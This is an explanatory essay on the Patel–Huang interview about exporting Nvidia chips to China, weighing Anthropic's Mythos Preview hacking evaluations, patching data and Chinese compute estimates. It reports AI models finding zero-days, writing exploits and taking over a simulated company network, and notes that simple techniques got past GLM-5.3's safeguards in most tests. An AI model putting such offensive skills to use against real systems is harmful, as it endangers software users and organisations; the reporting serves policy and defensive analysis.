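# Dwarkesh Patel's questions to Jensen Huang about selling China chips that could train Mythos-class cyber models

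## The interview, the Mythos model and the chips in dispute

In April 2026 the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run many of the world's leading AI models. They argued for about 37 minutes over whether Nvidia should sell such chips to China. Patel based his argument on Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had announced on 7 April but declined to release to the public, largely because of its skill at breaking into software. He asked whether it would threaten American companies and national security if Chinese labs and the Chinese government had the chips to train a similar model and run millions of copies of it. Huang replied that China already had enough chips, and that the United States would harm itself by giving up the Chinese market.

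The exchange is part of a longer dispute over export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. In *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, Barry (2026) dated the interview to 15 April and read it as a test of what a company such as Nvidia owes its country when it sells strategic technology.

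### The conversation

*Jensen Huang*, the transcript Patel published with the recording, divides the conversation into five parts. The part on China runs from 57:36 to 1:35:06 in a recording of about 1 hour 43 minutes. Before it, Patel asks about Nvidia's hold on scarce components, Google's rival AI chips, and why Nvidia does not become a large cloud company itself. Huang had spent much of an hour explaining why customers find it hard to leave Nvidia, and he drew on that explanation when the talk turned to China. Patel mentions that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview "a couple days ago", so he probably recorded the interview about a week before publishing it.

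Patel told Huang at the outset that he did not know what he thought about selling chips to China, and that he liked to play devil's advocate against his guests. He had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of export controls, why America and China could not both have "a country of geniuses in the datacenter". With Huang he took the opposite side, and at one point quoted Amodei to him. Patel assembled the case against selling for the interview and never claimed it as his own conviction, so it has to be judged on its evidence.

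### Claude Mythos Preview

Much of that evidence concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Whoever finds one first can use it against every machine that runs the software, until the makers learn of the flaw and users install a fix.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Patel's example to Huang was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.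 The maintainers of both programs had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic announced them.

To attack a machine through a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to do something the machine's owner never permitted. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared how well the new model and Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the protections that surround this code in a real browser, so the figure overstates what an attacker would achieve against an ordinary user, but the gap between the two models is still very large. The researchers also reported that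 Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for cyber tasks. Carlini and colleagues explained that its skill at them came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work. This matters for the argument about chips because it suggests that a lab in any country could produce a similar model by building one that programs well enough, even if the lab never set out to make a weapon.

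Outsiders could not check most of the findings in April, because the software's makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest to keep them from attackers. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand, and in 89% of them they assigned exactly the same severity as the model.

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February. It explained in its *System Card* (2026) that it had decided against a general release largely because the model's cyber skills help attackers break into software as well as helping defenders repair it. The company's formal risk policy did not require the restriction.

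Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software before models of similar ability reached people who would misuse them. The launch partners were the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; Apple; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In October 2026, it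 moved the members into a broader programme for vetted security teams.

Nvidia, which is on the list of partners, had joined an effort based on the premise that models of this kind are dangerous in the wrong hands. Barry observes that Huang did not mention this to Patel.

### Independent tests of the model

Anthropic had a commercial interest in giving a striking account of its own model, so outside tests carry extra weight. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One kind used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

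AISI's harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and few of the defensive tools that companies commonly use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

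The institute soon received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts; the earlier version had failed to finish that one. GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Glasswing's members were using the newer version, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group. AISI's first results therefore understate the capabilities of the model that Patel and Huang were discussing.

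Patel had firm grounds for treating Mythos Preview as a leap in turning software flaws into attacks, but weaker grounds for treating it as a leap in finding them. Epoch AI's review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and placed the model some seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In the review, the evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organisations together recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a code library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

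Newer models have since gone well past Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, one with about the cyber ability Mythos Preview had in April, for general use with safeguards against hacking (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By November, its restricted Mythos 5.2 had scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attack tasks. Epoch AI had earlier listed Mythos Preview at 29.2% on that test, though the test may have changed in between.

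### Computing power, from factory to model

Labs use computing power, known in the industry as compute and supplied mostly by AI chips, to train models and to run them. In training, the chips pass enormous amounts of text and code through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correct those numbers a little at a time until the network's output improves. Running the finished model is called inference. Each copy of the model occupies chips while it runs, so a lab with more chips can run more copies at once.

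The search for flaws in OpenBSD shows what inference can achieve. Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of Mythos Preview in parallel, each searching a different file. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. More computing power also helps a single copy. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, on each attempt at AISI's simulated networks, and the results were still improving when the model reached that limit.

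Nvidia designs its chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to others. Patel outlined the process at the start of the interview, and Huang agreed. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. TSMC makes the logic, the part of the chip that calculates, and packages it with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Other firms in Taiwan then assemble the packages into racks for data centres.

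Four things largely decide how much useful work comes out of such a rack, and the two men argued about all of them.

- **Process node.** This is the generation of manufacturing, named in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and generally uses less electricity for each calculation. Patel described Nvidia as moving from 3 nanometres to 2 and then 1.6, while Chinese manufacturers remained at 7, because export controls deny them the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.
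- **Memory.** High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the logic. If it cannot deliver data fast enough, the logic stands idle, and for that reason memory speed often limits both training and inference. Huang credited China with plenty of HBM2, a version that Barry places several generations behind the best.
- **Connections and software.** A large model is spread over many chips that must constantly exchange results, so a fast network can make up for some of the weakness of each chip. Software matters as well, above all CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors. Huang told Patel that transistors had improved by only about 75% between two recent generations of Nvidia chips, while performance had risen fiftyfold. The performance figure refers to energy efficiency. Huang himself had announced a 35-fold gain, and he took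 the higher number from an article by a writer he called only Dylan. He used the comparison to argue that the process node counts for less than people think.
- **Electricity.** Older chips need more power for the same work. A country with power to spare can run more of them, provided that it can make or buy enough.

The Nvidia chips in the argument come from three successive generations. The oldest is Hopper, which includes the H200. Huang said that labs had trained most of the models then in use on Hopper. Blackwell followed about three years after Hopper, and Vera Rubin, the newest, was due to reach data centres later in 2026. Huang described Vera Rubin as a product for the United States, which he said should always have the best chips and get them first.

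The Chinese technology company Huawei makes a competing AI chip, the 910C. Patel's own rough estimate was that it has a half to a third of the H200's calculating speed, memory and memory bandwidth. Huang did not contest this, but replied that Chinese buyers use twice as many. Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, and Patel later cited this against Huang's claim that developers cannot easily leave Nvidia.

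In April 2026, Nvidia could legally sell the H200 and less advanced chips to China if it obtained a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had agreed in January to consider such applications case by case, on the conditions in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

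## What Patel asked, and how chips would lead to cyber attacks

Patel raised his worry about Chinese access to chips with Huang in at least seven ways. The table lists them in the order he raised them, with Huang's first response to each. Huang uses "American tech stack" to mean US chips and the software and developer tools built on them.

| Patel | Huang's immediate reply |
|---|---|
| If Chinese labs and the Chinese government had the chips to train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies, would that threaten American companies and national security? | Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and China has plenty of the same kind. |
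| Is it not better for American companies to reach this level first and prepare society before China gets there? | America should always be first and have more, but Patel's argument works only if China has no computing power at all. |
| If Chinese companies reach the next Mythos first, on Nvidia hardware, how is that good? | It is not good, he said three times, "so let's not let it happen." |
| If Chinese developers build on the American tech stack, how would that stop them from launching such attacks? | "There's no guarantee either way." |
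| If the chips can run a model that exploits zero-days in all American software, how is that not a weapon? | Researchers and governments should talk, with China included, and make sure that people do not use the technology that way. |
| Any marginal compute helps, because a lab with more of it can train a better model. | Patel should acknowledge that any marginal sale benefits the American technology industry. |
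| Leaving the benefits aside, does Huang acknowledge that selling the chips has a potential cost? | The potential cost is that America's chip industry gives up the world's second-largest market. |

Marginal compute is the computing power that one more sale of chips adds to a buyer's existing supply. Patel's line about it was a claim, not a question, but it belongs on the list because he presented it as central to his argument. Two other passages are nearly versions of the same question. Patel asked how shipping chips to China keeps the United States ahead, and Huang answered that Nvidia had Vera Rubin for the United States. Later Patel asked whether America should want to minimise China's ability to build such a model first and deploy it widely. Huang said he wanted America to be ahead and added, "We can control that."

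By Barry's count, Patel asked "one question six different ways". Six is a fair count, though the number depends on how one divides the conversation. But Patel did not ask for the same thing each time, and he never used Barry's wording of the question.

### Threat, cost and responsibility

In Barry's version, the question is what responsibility the seller bears if an adversary uses American-made computing power to train models with Mythos's cyber abilities. The word "responsibility" does not appear in the China section of the transcript, where Patel first asked about a threat and ended by asking about a downside.

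The threat from a model depends on what it can do and who controls it. A Mythos-class model in hostile hands could endanger American companies even if Nvidia had never sold a chip abroad. The harm from a chip sale is how much more danger there would be, or how much sooner it would arrive, than without the sale. If Chinese labs already owned every chip they needed for such a model, the threat would be as serious as Patel feared, but the sale would add nothing to it. Most of Huang's replies were arguments of this kind. He seldom denied that the model was dangerous, and argued that Nvidia's sales would make little difference.

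Responsibility concerns Nvidia's own conduct, and answers about the threat and the cost don't settle it. Nvidia could accept both and still hold that its only duty is to obey the export rules, leaving the government to weigh danger against benefit. It might also owe the government a frank account of what its chips can do even if its sales did no harm, which is close to what Barry thinks.

The China section of Patel's transcript is titled "Should we be selling AI chips to China?", where "we" means the United States, so he was arguing about policy. Huang's silence on what a seller owes the country is weaker evidence of evasion than Barry makes it out to be, because Patel didn't ask him about that. Patel did explicitly ask him to acknowledge a downside, and Huang answered by naming a different one.

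### From chips to attacks

Patel never laid out his whole argument at once. Assembled from his various turns in the conversation, it runs as follows.

1. Chinese manufacturers are stuck at the 7-nanometre process node and cannot make enough good chips. China has electricity to spare, so every chip it imports adds to its computing power.
2. Labs with more computing power train better models, and reach any given level of ability sooner. This step depends on training compute.
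3. American labs have so far arrived first and can give defenders early access. The sooner a Chinese lab catches up, the less time defenders have to patch their software. Training compute matters here too, because it helps to fix the date on which the head start ends.
4. Once a lab has the model, more chips allow it to run more copies at the same time. This step depends on inference compute.
5. Someone directs those copies at American systems. Chips make this possible, but a person or a government has to decide on it.

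Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. But he granted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, so his argument is about timing and scale. Huang treated it as an argument about a threshold, saying that China already had the computing power it needed and that more chips would change nothing. Patel replied that he had no key threshold in mind.

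Some arithmetic shows how the two positions fit together. A training run that needs C calculations takes C/R days on chips that perform R calculations a day. New chips that add r calculations a day shorten the run by C/R − C/(R + r) days. If a run would take 100 days on a lab's existing chips, a purchase that increases the lab's capacity by a quarter cuts it to 80 days, and defenders lose 20 days. If the lab had started with four times as many chips, the run would take 25 days, and the same purchase would save only about a day and a half.

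The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Extra chips always help a lab that can use them, as Patel said, though Huang was also right that they help less when the lab already has many. So on this step they disagreed less about principle than about how many chips Chinese labs can bring together for one project.

The formula covers a single training run, but labs also use chips to test ideas before a run. Patel raised this when Huang pointed out that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Huang saw this as a reason to think China would manage without American chips. Patel thought it made the chips more dangerous, because computing power makes those researchers productive. He mentioned that the founder of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and the leaders of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, had described compute as their bottleneck. If they were right, imported chips would speed up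 the research as well as the final run, and the arithmetic above understates the effect.

### A thousand hackers or a million

Patel told Huang that inference compute matters because a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. He chose the numbers to illustrate scale and did not calculate them from a count of chips. The April tests give some idea of what the difference would mean.

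Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. A thousand copies of Mythos Preview could do those runs simultaneously, and a million copies could search a thousand programs of similar size at once. At the same price per run, the larger search would cost less than $20 million. Many governments could pay that, so they would be limited by the supply of chips.

But fewer copies can do the same work by running longer. If each run took an hour, a thousand copies would need a thousand hours, or about six weeks, to finish what a million copies could do in one hour. That is much less than the months maintainers have often needed to fix the flaws Anthropic reported. So a thousand copies are already enough to make the search for flaws dangerous, and more copies mainly make it faster.

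The number of copies matters more in the attack itself. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If real networks were as weakly defended as that one, a thousand copies each attacking a different network would take over about 300, and a million would take over about 300,000. Sending all of them against a single network would help the attacker little, because ten independent attempts at that success rate already give a 97% chance that at least one works, and on a real network the first failures might alert the defenders. Inference compute therefore matters most to an attacker who wants to hit many targets at once, before the victims can warn one another.

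ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* agrees with Patel that inference compute matters a great deal. It also gives some evidence for the last step in his chain, the decision to attack, by noting that American defenders have caught Chinese hackers inside power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines in recent years.

Patel explained that step least. He spoke of Chinese companies, labs and the government together, but a firm that buys chips to run a customer-service chatbot has no obvious reason to attack an American bank with them. His argument depends on the chips or the model reaching someone who would attack. The government might take over either one, or the lab might publish the model for anyone to use.

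### How long the head start lasted

Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that in one comparison GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

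Zhipu had released the model by early September, so the head start over this public Chinese rival lasted about five months from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reached a similar view twelve days before Anthropic published its analysis, describing GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues also reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

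The release changes Patel's argument about inference. Once a model's parameters are public, people in any country can rent chips and run it, so limiting China's supply restrains only the attackers who depend on that supply. His argument about training is unaffected, since a lab with fewer chips may still take longer to produce the model. Patel had granted that China would eventually have a Mythos-class model, so his case on timing now depends on whether a delay of five months, or a few months more, helps defenders much.

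### What defenders fixed

Patel imagined Anthropic holding its model back for a month, during which American companies would "patch up all their vulnerabilities". About 50 initial Glasswing partners ran Mythos Preview on their own code, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). No comparable figure exists for repairs, so outsiders can't tell how close the companies came to patching everything. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never enter Anthropic's public record.

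There is one indirect sign that organisations can fix security problems quickly in systems they control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced these repairs in November. The figure is the company's own, and a "security issue" can be much less serious than a zero-day in a widely used browser, so it cannot replace the partners' missing numbers.

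The public record covers open-source software, which anyone may inspect and which much commercial software contains. Anthropic searches this code and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed the company's first public count, which came six weeks after the launch. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and 97 had been patched. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share rose from 6% to 12%.

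Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, arrived at a lower number. He counted only 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault (2026) compared this with 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that the ledger did not show as fixed (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine).

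The two sets of figures cover almost the same flaws, since 217 and 4,866 make 5,083, so they must differ in which flaws count as fixed. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The ledger may lag behind, because Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before it shares full technical details. VulnCheck's own tracking also suggests that the ledger is incomplete. The firm credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws, which is more than twice 217, although a CVE entry does not prove that the flaw has been fixed. The figure of 629 is probably nearer the truth, and it still leaves seven of every eight reported flaws unpatched.

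New reports are also arriving faster than patches. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws to maintainers, who patched another 532, or about a hundred a month. VulnCheck found that Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

Much of the delay comes from human checking. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after this review. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, concluded that the main difficulty was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and noted that many open-source maintainers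 are volunteers with little time.

Some of the reports waste that time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November, according to Poireault, he had published 34 of them. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as minor, and not yet ruled on the rest. Curl is one unusually well-examined project, and Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked across all projects. But the reviewers judge only whether a flaw is real, and a real flaw may be one that the maintainer sees no need to fix or that somebody else has already reported. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld too much detail for outsiders to make sense of its figures. The ledger has since become fuller, but it still omits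 the name of the affected project until the disclosure period ends.

A patch protects nobody until users install it, and it can help attackers, who may study the change to learn where the flaw was. This is why the industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, a custom Anthropic described in its first report on Glasswing. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a working attack has fallen sharply from 771 days in 2018.

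Patel's claim that a lead lets defenders prepare is therefore only partly true. A month would have been far too short for open-source software, and even five months were not enough. But because repairs are slow, each additional month still helps. Maintainers were fixing about a hundred flaws a month, and the Glasswing partners were fixing an unknown number more. Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so the maintainers' repairs may have reduced the danger by more than their share of the total suggests. A delay in China's progress would have given defenders time to continue this work, but not to finish it.

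A model developed outside China could also end the defenders' head start. On AISI's company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview's first result. Anthropic wrote in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it no longer expects flaws to stay private for months. From 1 January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it discloses a serious flaw, and 45 days for lesser ones, with exceptions for software that takes longer to repair, such as critical infrastructure. For serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day limit without being disclosed, maintainers have 30 more days before the details go public. Because attackers can use several capable models, withholding chips from one country protects defenders only until the next comparable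 model becomes available elsewhere.

So far, few of the flaws that Anthropic found have led to known attacks. VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 listed in the CVE catalogue. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a person without an account read a site's database. Similarly, Blanco cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

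This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is a poor test of what Patel described. Defenders already knew about the 442 flaws, whereas Patel feared attackers who would find a flaw first and tell no one. Victims may take months to notice a careful intrusion, and even then they may not learn which model the intruder used. The share may also be low partly because turning a flaw into an exploit has taken skilled work, and Mythos Preview improved most at that work.

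## Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power

Huang gave several reasons for his claim that China already had enough computing power for a Mythos-class model, and some are much stronger than others.

According to Huang, Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and China had plenty of the same capacity. He told Patel that China manufactures 60% of the world's mainstream chips, maybe more. He said a Chinese lab could combine four or ten times as many 7-nanometre chips, because AI work can run on many chips in parallel, and that China's cheap electricity would make up for their inefficiency. He called those chips "essentially Hopper" and therefore "plenty good". He added that Huawei had just had the biggest year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips. He also thought that hardware matters less than people assume,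 because transistors were improving by about 25% a year while better algorithms could bring a tenfold gain, and China had the researchers to find them.

The one-tenth estimate and China's lack of extreme ultraviolet machines supported Patel's position, and he added that the HBM2 memory Huang mentioned might be almost ten times slower than the memory in Nvidia's newest chips. Patel also cited complaints from the leaders of Chinese labs about a lack of compute, but he acknowledged that American labs say the same. The complaints therefore show that Chinese labs could use more chips, but not that they have too few to train a particular model.

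### What Anthropic needed for Mythos

Huang's word "mundane" is hard to check. The training section of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the data and the later fine-tuning but doesn't name the chips or give the amount of computing power. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, wrote that the model has about 10 trillion parameters and that Anthropic trained it on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this in his critique of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, but the quoted passage gives no source for it. Even if Wildeford is right, the number of parameters isn't enough to work out how much computing power the training took, because that also depends on the amount of training data.

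Anthropic's total computing power sets a rough upper limit on what it used to train Mythos. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a Hopper chip) with the same calculating speed on paper. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic probably had access to at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half a million of these came from Trainium chips at Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana. Anthropic's staff already had an early version of Mythos in February 2026, so the company must have done most of the training with roughly these resources. Because it also had to serve customers and run experiments, half a million H100-equivalents is a generous guess at what the training run used, and the real number may be far lower.

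### How much China has

Even by that generous measure, China has enough AI chips in total. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s worldwide, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it, or about a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published a week after the interview, estimates China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million, based on both supply and demand. A training run the size of all of Project Rainier would use about a fifth of ChinaTalk's total, or half of Epoch AI's.

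Patel's ratio is also fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That makes the American total about seven times the Chinese one.

Huang gave a very different ratio later in the conversation, when he wanted to show that America was safely ahead. He said the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else in the world. This is far from Epoch AI's estimates, and it makes it hard to believe his claim that China had "plenty". If the American total was about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a hundredth of it would be about 140,000, less than a third of what Anthropic had at Project Rainier alone. Huang may have been speaking loosely, but the two claims can't both be right unless Mythos took very little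 computing power to train.

His figure of 60% may be accurate, but it has little bearing on AI. ChinaTalk suggests it comes from a 2024 projection by Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, about new Chinese factories for older chips. These chips control car engines and washing machines, and a modern AI chip calculates thousands of times faster. ChinaTalk estimates that only about a million of the chips China makes are relevant to AI.

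A lab also can't benefit from a large national total unless it can gather enough chips for its own project. China's chips are spread among competing companies. The Chinese state could in principle force them to pool their chips, but Mowshowitz thinks it won't, and that the situation would be more frightening if it did.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Anthropic trained Mythos for 60 days on all of Project Rainier, Horinger would need about a year to do the same work. If Anthropic used only a fifth of Project Rainier for those 60 days, Horinger would need about 74 days, before any losses from weaker software. The first case would support Patel and the second would support Huang, but Anthropic has not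 published how much computing power it used to train Mythos.

### How many chips Huawei makes

When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang replied, "A ton. Millions. Millions is way more than Anthropic has." Independent estimates of Huawei's record year are lower. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, updated in September 2026, estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis had projected almost the same number for Huawei in 2025 and estimated 507,000 for 2024. The two years together come to about 1.3 million.

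Huang could reach "millions" by counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip, since Huawei's leading chips contain two logic dies each. Forecasts for 2026 also differ in what they count. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million finished chips that year. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 chips with two dies each.

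Huang's comparison with Anthropic also fails after adjusting for chip speed. Even if all 800,000 of Huawei's chips from 2025 had been 910Cs, each with about four fifths of an H100's speed on paper, they would have equaled about 630,000 H100s. Anthropic alone probably had the equivalent of more than a million, and Huawei's chips have to serve all of China.

Huang said that China had plenty of logic chips, and he was right about that part of the supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, would soon have enough advanced capacity that it would no longer limit Huawei's production.

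Memory is the main constraint on China's computing power. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before American export controls on it took effect. Huawei also got around export controls to obtain logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found logic from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's record year is therefore weaker evidence of what China can make alone than Huang implied.

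Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. In its breakdown of Huawei's production for that year, HBM is so scarce that about 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use the rest of the stockpile along with smuggled memory, about 240,000 use HBM made in China, and the remaining 80,000 use smuggled memory. Together, Huawei's chips provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With Chinese HBM alone, that figure could stay at around 1% through 2028.

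Patel argued mostly that China's memory was slow. His case would have been stronger if he had pointed out that China had too little of it.

### Whether 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper"

The comparison with Hopper depends on the Huawei chip and how precisely it has to calculate. AI models can work with numbers stored in 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but halving the bits lets a chip designed for it do about twice as many calculations a second. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives a speed for a system of 384 Huawei 910Cs, which can be divided by 384 to get the speed of one chip. The table combines that result with figures from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk. All the speeds are theoretical peaks, and a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

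| Chip | Calculating speed (petaFLOPs) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 at 16 bits | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 at 8 bits; 2 at 4 bits | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 0.99 at 16 bits; 1.98 at 8 bits | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 13.5 at 4 bits | 8 |

At 16 bits, the 910C is about four fifths as fast as the H200, so Huang's description is fair. But the 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format that the H200 uses to double its speed. For a lab that trains in that format, the 910C is only about two fifths as fast, which is within Patel's estimate of a half to a third. Its memory is about two thirds as fast as the H200's.

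The 910C, however, owes much of its performance to Taiwanese logic and Korean memory. Huawei's newer 950 series depends much more on SMIC, so it is a better test of Chinese 7-nanometre manufacturing. Its best version is about half as fast as Hopper at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. Chinese 7-nanometre chips are therefore in the same class as Hopper, but weaker.

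Patel only slightly overstated the gap in memory speed. Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation reaches 22 terabytes a second, about seven times the 910C's speed. The gap between the 910C and Hopper, the generation Huang had in mind, is much smaller.

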